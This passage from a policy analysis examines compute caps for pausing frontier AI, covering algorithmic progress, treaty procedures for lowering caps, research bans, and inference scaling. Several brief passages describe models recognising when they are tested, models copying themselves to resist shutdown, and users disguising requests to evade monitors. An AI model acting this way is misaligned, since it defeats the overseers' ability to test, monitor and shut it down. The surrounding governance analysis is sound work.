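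A sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of j shortens the life of a cap by ln(j)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which efficiency normally grows each year. If efficiency triples each year, another invention as useful as the transformer would cut the 4.2 years in the table to 2.4. A gain at the top of the interval would leave less than nine months.

The average rate already includes the transformer, so adding a jump on top of it counts some of the progress twice. Total progress over a decade might be the same whether it comes steadily or in jumps, but a treaty has to hold throughout the decade. If a capability needs five times the cap, steady threefold annual progress would give governments about a year and a half to respond, while another jump like the transformer would give them no time. A regulator who plans by the average would be unprepared for an early jump, which could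 let someone train a model that nobody can reliably delete, and would gain little from a late one, because governments wouldn't know they had extra time.

Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, brought a more recent but smaller jump. Epoch AI finds that its index of the best models' capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Part of that gain comes from extra compute at inference. Still, a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been only slightly too low over the following year, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

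The same researchers tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration from benchmark scores. In simulations where the pace of progress doubled, their method usually caught the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. A regulator could use such a signal as a reason to investigate, but it works only for models whose scores are public, so it would miss a laboratory that kept a better method secret.

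Barnett also considers an entirely new approach to AI that needs far less compute, and calls this more speculative. Such an approach could make any compute cap useless, and its arrival can't be predicted from past trends.

### Who gains from better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model. This helps everyone, including the richest companies, so those companies stay ahead even as others reach their earlier level.

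Without a cap, the performance effect combines with growing budgets. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the largest training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and they reach the capability in about 13 months. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, only the methods improve, and reaching the capability takes 8.4 years. If methods improve tenfold a year, it takes about nine months without the cap and four years with it. A cap can therefore still delay a dangerous capability by years, even as better algorithms steadily weaken it.

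That calculation is consistent with the history. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale and 5–40% to better pre-training methods. A cap therefore leaves only the smaller source of improvement.

The cap does not slow the access effect, which is the growth in the number of developers able to train models that stay under it. Chips for machine learning have been doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, so more people can afford a legal run even if training methods don't improve. Because the cap limits the leading developers, the others catch up with them. After a few years, a great many universities and companies might be able to train models about as good as the best new ones allowed.

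A fixed cap removes a safeguard that Pilz and colleagues rely on. They expect large companies to discover dangerous capabilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. The large companies' stronger models could also help build defences, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. Under a cap, the first developer to reach a dangerous capability could be one of hundreds, with others close behind and no stronger new model available to defend against it.

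How serious this is depends on the danger. Losing the warning period matters if the worry is criminals with hacking tools, but someone who fears a superintelligence that nobody can control will see little value in the warning, because it would come only after a large company had built one.

### Whether the trend would continue under a cap

The table would be too pessimistic if a capability needed some minimum amount of compute. Ho and colleagues give some reason to suspect such a floor. If the rate they estimated had held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, but they saw no reduction of even 10,000 times in their data. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

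Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold. The 10^24 column requires a hundredfold fall, which is not much bigger. The 10^22 column is less credible because it requires a ten-thousandfold fall, for which Ho and colleagues found no precedent.

Algorithmic progress has slowed in older fields of computing. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced families of classical algorithms, such as those for sorting, and found that improvements became rarer after the 1970s. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, and researchers may have used up the easy ideas for others. Scher's data may show a similar slowdown. By September 2025, nobody had beaten the April 2024 record for least compute at one of the lowest levels on his index. But developers have little reason to keep reducing the compute needed for weak models,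 so perhaps nobody tried. A minimum compute requirement would protect a cap only if it were above the cap, and nobody knows what the minimum for superintelligence is.

Algorithmic progress might also slow under a cap because much of it depends on growing compute. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeded 20,000-fold, and most of it came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, developers made much of their measured progress by using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a cap would cut off that source of progress. But the extrapolation goes more than five orders of magnitude beyond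 the experiments, so it is weak support for relying on a slowdown.

Large experiments also matter. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A cap would stop companies from testing ideas at the largest scales, but this would slow progress under the cap less than it might seem, because developers limited to 10^24 FLOP need ideas that work at that scale and can test them directly. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A compute cap does not limit work on data.

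It is still unclear whether higher benchmark scores mean more dangerous models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it better at anything else. This would make progress look faster than it is. The paper also compares its capability scale with the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and finds that the two agree fairly well. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

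They estimate that, with training compute fixed, better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. By their conversion, the time horizon would roughly triple every year under a cap, compared with the 7.6-fold yearly growth they find among leading models. Given their uncertainty about the 0.3 figure, yearly growth under a cap could be anywhere between about 1.4-fold and 6.3-fold.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so scores on them are weak evidence about a model's abilities in biology or deception, but an AI would need software skill to speed up AI research. Even in software, danger may not rise in step with the scores, because new abilities can appear abruptly. A cap could therefore work for years, while the models it allows improve slowly, and then fail because the next model it allows is dangerous.

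## Lowering the cap over time and restricting research

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a compute cap does not pause AI development by itself, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that stay under it. Governments could lower the cap to compensate or restrict the research behind these improvements, and the more detailed proposals do both.

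### Who can lower the cap

Under Miotti's treaty, member states would meet in Geneva one year after it took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the cap. The treaty recognizes that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. An international agency would adjust the cap, but the treaty obliges states only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. The articles on revision contain no voting rule. If the conference worked by consensus, as the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do, one country with a promising new model could block any reduction. Countries that wanted a lower cap could still impose it at home.

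Under MIRI's proposal, the director-general of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a cluster must be housed in a declared facility, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body would propose less urgent changes, which either country could veto. All member states would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the executive council could amend it. The council would also appoint the director-general and could remove them.

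MIRI says that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but the requirement also makes them hard to tighten. If the director-general cut the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the United States objected because American companies were about to train models close to the old limit, the old cap would return after thirty days. The companies would have been delayed by a month, about as long as a run of 10^24 FLOP takes on 1,000 H100s at 35% of peak speed.

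China could also stop those runs by refusing to approve them, because inspectors from both countries must approve almost every run above 10^22 FLOP. Either government could use this power to hold the effective cap at 10^22. If monitoring showed worrying behaviour, the technical body could also pause a whole class of runs for as long as it thought necessary, unless either country vetoed the pause. These powers make MIRI's version much faster to tighten in practice than its formal procedure suggests. They would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval, and a country that refused every run could expect its rival to do the same.

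Other proposals specify little more than who would revise the cap. Aguirre proposes an international agency, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel. PauseAI leaves the question open.

A slow procedure for revising the cap matters more when training methods improve faster. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the last revision to train a model as good as the best one that is legal now.

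| Time since the last revision | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty days | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| One year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Three years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

At the slow rate, legal models would gain the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute between yearly conferences, enough to take them from the cap to the compute of DeepSeek-V3. At the fast rate, they would gain nearly the equivalent of a jump from the cap to GPT-4.5. The conference could allow for this by setting each year's cap at the level needed by the end of that year, about 3.3 × 10^23 in the slow case and 1.7 × 10^22 in the fast one. The fast rate mostly reflects catching up with existing models, so it matters more in the first year or two of a pause than later.

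Neither Miotti nor MIRI makes the cap fall automatically each year. If it did, deadlock would favor parties that want a lower cap, because the cap would keep falling until the parties agreed to stop it. Without automatic reductions, a cap that is too high stays in place until they agree to lower it.

### Finding out what small models can do

A regulator needs to know what developers can achieve below a cap to tell whether it is too high. MIRI proposes testing the models that developers legally train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Officials of the technical body would run the tests, either in its own facilities or in monitored data centres. By comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they could see how capable models are at each level and whether the same compute produces a more capable model than it did the year before. They would also track new ways of prompting, since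 a better prompt can get more out of an old model without further training.

If the rest of MIRI's agreement worked, though, these tests would show only what developers can do with approved methods. A secret laboratory with a better method could use the same compute to build a more capable model than any the officials had seen. Legal developers would also have little reason to maximize general ability. Testing a hospital group's diagnostic model, for example, would reveal little about how capable a model someone could build with the same compute if that were the goal. Zhang and colleagues also found that many developers fall well short of the best results at their level of compute.

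The regulator could train its own models with the best methods it knew, but it would then be doing the research that the agreement forbids, and would have to guard what might be the strongest model in the world. Miotti would accept something like this, because he wants his agency to study highly powerful systems to learn how to control them.

The tests are also unreliable. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He therefore treats an unexplained gain in test scores as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. A regulator who waited for proof that the cap was too high would not get it until someone had trained a dangerous model. The technical body would have to propose reductions based on trends, and then persuade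 two governments to give up useful models on that evidence.

### Why a cap cannot fall forever

Each reduction in the cap lets smaller clusters reach it. Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions. If the technical body cut the cap to a third, it would also have to cut the limit on undeclared clusters to about five chips to keep the training time at two years. A second cut of the same size would bring the limit below two chips. After a 48-fold reduction in the cap, the limit would be a third of an H100, or roughly one good gaming card. The cap would fall that far in three and a half years if it kept pace with threefold yearly progress, and in eleven months if yearly progress were sixtyfold. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong for them to try.

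Inspectors would probably lose track of clusters well before that point. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the cap falls. Inspectors inside a facility can check each chip however low the cap is, and if they lose confidence they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from a few factories, although smaller secret factories might become practical if dangerous training needed much less compute.

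Finding hidden chips is harder, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records and company documents are more useful for identifying who owns chips than where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. It was looking only for very large sites, so governments with search powers should do better. The 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a company, some in China and some belonging to smaller firms or unknown owners, would be enough for about 280,000 clusters of 16.

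### Banning research as well as training

If a cap can fall only so far before nobody can enforce it, advocates need to slow the progress that forces it down. MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or drastically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
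- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip restrictions would help keep secret data centres from becoming easier to hide. A better chip does not change how many operations a training run needs, but it does them faster and with less electricity, so the data centre can be smaller.

A division of the technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

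MIRI also proposes a whitelist of approved training techniques. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on the list. The restriction would cover the architecture, the choice and creation of training data, the reinforcement-learning algorithms and the optimiser, which is the procedure for turning errors into changes to the parameters. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not judge whether an unfamiliar one was dangerous. However, harmless improvements, such as a way to train medical models with less electricity, would also have to wait for approval.

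The list would make secret discoveries less useful. Someone who found a better method on a small hidden cluster would probably want to use it on a large one, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Scher therefore considers this one of the most valuable checks. It would not help against a group with enough hidden chips to do the final training itself.

PauseAI suggests a narrower restriction, on publishing new training algorithms and ways to run models more efficiently. It would enforce this the way governments enforce bans on illegal pornography. It also suggests limiting advances in chip-making, chip design and new kinds of computing, such as photonic and quantum machines, because it expects that people will one day be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less. If a company found a way to train a model with a third of the compute, PauseAI's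 publication rule would keep the method from competitors, but the company could still use it in its next legal training run. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would reject the code for that run.

Nobody knows how much a research ban would slow progress. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative, because most companies, investors and scientists obey the law. If the yearly rate of improvement fell to a tenth on a logarithmic scale, threefold yearly progress would become about 12% a year, and a hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take about 42 years instead of four. Even if progress had been sixtyfold a year, the same fall would take 11 years. These estimates are probably too optimistic, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, and progress would then slow by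 less than nine-tenths. But even a ban that worked half as well would delay progress for longer than any realistic series of reductions in the cap.

### Objections to restricting research

MIRI agrees with its critics that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defends an exception for AI by citing precedents. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The government also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

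These precedents only weakly support a ban on AI research. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. The Asilomar scientists gave up a few experiments and continued the rest of their research, whereas MIRI would forbid the main work of many AI researchers, possibly for decades. MIRI's argument for the ban depends on the danger of superintelligence, and the history of nuclear secrecy does little to justify the ban to someone who doubts that danger.

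The boundaries of the ban would also be hard to draw. For example, a hospital group might find a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual data. This is medical research, which the draft encourages, but the method might work just as well for a chatbot. The transformer itself was first designed for machine translation, and a reviewer in 2017 might well have classed it as an application. MIRI would let researchers ask the technical body for rulings. Scher suggests that organisations doing sensitive work register their plans in advance, but he acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Because the penalties would be severe and the boundary uncertain, many scientists would avoid legal work close to it.

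Secret research is a greater threat to the cap. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s, and MIRI's proposal would leave clusters of 16 undeclared. But Scher argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Skilled people are also scarce enough for governments to track a large share of them. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top conferences draw about 70,000 people. MIRI acknowledges, however, that an entirely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

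To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. They would also track where those people worked and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may already interview staff at the sites they visit. MIRI would allow the researcher's own government to supervise the interview, to prevent misconduct. This protects honest scientists, but a scientist in a secret state programme would have to disclose the work in front of the government running it.

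The draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher would consider paying them too. He lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including sting operations and lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects, and automated code review to be the best way to monitor organisations that have declared themselves.

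Governments could abuse almost all of these measures. Officials who wanted to silence a scientist could accuse her of doing restricted research, search her home and read her files. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate science, and suggests automated checks that alert a human only when something looks wrong. MIRI replies that letting a company build a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people poses a greater danger of tyranny. That is a reason to accept some intrusion, but it doesn't show that a surveillance system would stay limited to AI research once governments had built it.

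### When AI systems do the research

The checks on researchers assume that people do the research. MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models because MIRI judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much. If that stops being true, a company could do forbidden research in a permitted data centre by running a permitted model.

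When Scher wrote in June 2026, the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, but people still played an important part. He expects their role to shrink substantially within several years. He thinks that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

Small hidden clusters would become more dangerous once AI could do the work of experts. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but would then need only chips. With 16 undeclared H100s, a group could use eight to run a capable open-weight model and eight for experiments as large as those behind many past innovations. It would have no staff to interview and few potential whistleblowers.

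One defence Scher considers is software that reads everything models write on monitored chips and flags AI research, as companies already do for other misuse. But users could disguise their requests, and because running a model takes few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. Governments could allow chips to run only approved models, but this resembles the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. They could also try to keep models from learning to do AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data. That would work only for future models, and people could keep running every capable open-weight model released before the agreement. So the longer governments wait, the riskier it becomes to exempt existing models.

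Automated research would be easier to inspect in some ways. Reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than reading a scientist's messages, and most declared chips would be under supervision anyway. Experiments would still need compute, and Scher says no public evidence settles how much a compute shortage holds back frontier research. If it holds research back a great deal, thousands of automated researchers sharing a few chips would achieve much less than their number suggests.

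### Which losses would be permanent

Barnett's August 2026 paper is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It lists 15 developments in four categories and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Category | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
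| Erosion of training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI and inference scaling | Training across scattered clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | | |
| Political feasibility | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

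Governments can't make people forget a method that works, even if they stop funding the research. Barnett explains why dangerous models are also hard to eliminate. Training leaves copies of a model on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. If the weights became public, people could run the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A model that could acquire computers and copy itself would be even harder to stop. A RAND report that Barnett cites discusses shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and Barnett thinks even these measures might fail.

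The ratings are one author's judgement, and Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt. They are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse, for example, but also writes that the widespread distribution of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. The general pattern is still plausible, because hostile politicians can change their minds or lose office, while a published algorithm or a leaked model stays available. A government that delays a cap until it has enough political support may find that enforcement has become impossible.

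Barnett also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed, so governments should act early. The same reasoning could justify almost any restriction on a technology whose dangers are unknown. The measures Barnett recommends now are fairly cheap, though, and none would require governments to set a cap yet. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, and encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them. They would also fund better monitoring technology, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China.

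## Capability gained after pre-training: reinforcement learning and inference scaling

Governments lower caps or restrict research to control training runs, but developers can also make a model more capable after pre-training, sometimes without further training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and o1 used far more compute on each answer than earlier models did.

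### Learning to reason at length

For this kind of reinforcement learning, a developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. The model writes out its reasoning on each attempt, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. After many rounds, the model gets better at splitting a hard problem into parts, finding its mistakes and trying another approach.

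The early gains took very little compute, because post-training had until then used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. With the new methods, tripling the post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had already estimated that some techniques improved a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost.

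In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, separated the effects of extra training and longer answers. Reinforcement learning made a model somewhat better even without longer chains of reasoning. The larger gain came from chains about 30 times longer, which the model could use productively only after the training. The compute used for each answer rose about 30-fold, but total training compute rose by only about 1%, so a rule based only on training compute would barely register the change.

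### Long chains and many attempts

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can use extra compute on a question. It can use the compute sequentially, by writing one longer chain of reasoning, or in parallel, by making many separate attempts, after which a program picks the best one or the most common answer.

The value of many attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

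1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500, if its attempts are independent. But someone has to find the correct attempt among the failures. This is easy for a computer program that must pass a set of tests, but picking the best of 500 business plans may be as hard as writing one. Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, and more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success.

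In both the theory and the published measurements, scores tend to rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Ord finds that using 100 times as much compute for inference commonly lifts a reasoning model's score on a difficult test from about 20% to about 80%. For some combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier.

### How much training compute inference can replace

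Well before o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute for inference. They studied five techniques, including repeated sampling and the tree search that game-playing programs use to look several moves ahead. The table lists their results alongside two newer measurements.

| Task | Extra inference | Training compute saved | Source |
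|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Code and formal proofs, which a computer can check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), at a score of 70% | 14 times as many tokens | About 10 times | Ruiloba Portilla |
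| Reasoning over long documents | About 10 times as many tokens | About 10 times | Ruiloba Portilla |

The last two rows come from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study written during a fellowship at MIRI that combines test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. To score 70% on the science questions, the best models with the larger amount of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and the best models with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

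Tokens are also a rough measure of compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute usually has fewer parameters, so it uses less compute per token. If developers scale parameters and data together, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, and generating 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much compute as the larger model uses. Substituting inference for training may therefore take less compute than the token counts suggest.

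The substitution has limits, though. Ruiloba Portilla found that, for models from every half-year of releases, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every test at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each increase in tokens, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP falls between the two models' training compute, and in this comparison longer reasoning didn't let the smaller model catch up.

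These results support a compute cap, but they have two weaknesses. First, the curves join the ten best results at each level of token use, which come from different models, so a flat stretch may show only that some models that use many tokens are not very good. Second, the results come from ordinary test runs. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling with a filter to pick the best answer, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found by far the largest savings.

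On most of the tests, newer models could also use more tokens before their scores peaked, so a regulator who measured this limit in one year could not assume it would stay the same.

### The cost of more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning started from such a small base that developers could increase it a great deal before it affected the total. Ord estimated its efficiency from charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for school students, using 100 times more inference raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

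Reinforcement learning needs so much compute partly because a model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training it gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord calculates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. He roughly estimates that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

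Reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of total training compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that fine-tuning adds about 1% is therefore out of date for models like Grok 4. A cap on pre-training alone would have counted only about half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in it raises total training compute 5.5-fold, from two units to eleven.

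Ord's estimates are fairly encouraging for a cap on total training compute. The first large gains took developers almost no compute, but further gains of the same kind would quickly use up what the cap allows.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the evidence for Ord's figures. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis. Reinforcement learning has probably also become more efficient since o1, as developers built better tasks and algorithms. In one set of experiments, at a much smaller scale, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. If that held for large models, a hundredfold increase in compute might achieve what Ord thinks would take a 10,000-fold increase. Reinforcement learning could then keep improving models under a cap for considerably longer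 than his figures imply.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

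Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would give the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself, presumably with better results. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for the necessary experiments, and that competition from Anthropic put it under pressure not to wait. GPT-5 therefore probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because of OpenAI's circumstances in 2025, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-6 Astra's training, and what it has disclosed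 is consistent with that expectation but doesn't prove it.

A cap set between the training compute of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the more capable model. The lower caps would have been harder to get around. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the full saving in Epoch's illustration were available, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below PauseAI's limit of 10^25 but about seven times MIRI's cap.

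Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A cap on individual runs would not cover the experiments that made the smaller run possible.

One commenter on a forum where pause advocates discuss strategy argued that PauseAI took shape when companies made progress by training ever larger models, and that its demand assumes stopping larger training runs would stop progress. The commenter said that because gains now come from inference, governments need rules for inference as well.

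The criticism is partly right. PauseAI's limits apply to training new models, so a company could keep improving an old model's results without breaking them. But the commenter was wrong that growth in training compute had more or less stopped, as Grok 4 shows. PauseAI's 2025 text would also forbid training a general model that its developer expected to score above 86% on MMLU, however little compute the training took, so it would cover a small but strong reasoning model.

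### Ord's case against training thresholds

Ord had made the more general argument earlier in 2025, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He offers a rule of thumb for comparing models:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute performs like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. A company could therefore stay far below a threshold and still get the abilities the threshold was meant to catch. Ord expects people to do this only for a few important tasks at first, because nobody could afford to multiply the cost of every question by 10,000.

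Ord's rule agrees quite well with the later measurements over a single step. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.2 to 1.4 orders of inference compute, each order of inference substitutes for about 0.7 to 0.85 of an order of training. Sources disagree about whether a developer can take four such steps. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that for most language tasks the trade-off would stop working after one or two orders of inference, and that only tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, would allow five or six. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus weaken Ord's example but do not remove the problem.

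Ord acknowledges the plateaus. He says that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference might waste most of it, and that getting past each plateau takes substantial research. He also thinks this research is moving quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off.

Two other effects he describes would help governments. A model that needs 100 times more compute per answer can serve only a hundredth as many users on the same chips, so a dangerous ability would spread more slowly. The first systems able to match people at a job might also cost more than people do, which would give officials and researchers time to study them.

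That delay might be short, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling, though estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that it falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given score. Another way of averaging the same data gives 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether the average includes the score level that o1 was the first to reach.

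To keep compute thresholds workable, Ord suggests using two. Governments would regulate any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose post-training had prepared it to benefit from heavy inference. He says this would make the rules more complex and less clear-cut. Under a ban, the lower threshold would usually be the one that limits leading developers, because they now routinely train their models to reason. Inspectors would also have to decide how much of this training makes a model subject to the lower threshold. Some pause advocates, including Miotti and MIRI, already want a cap at 10^24 for all models, so a second threshold would add nothing to their proposals unless it were set lower still.

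### Counting inference as training

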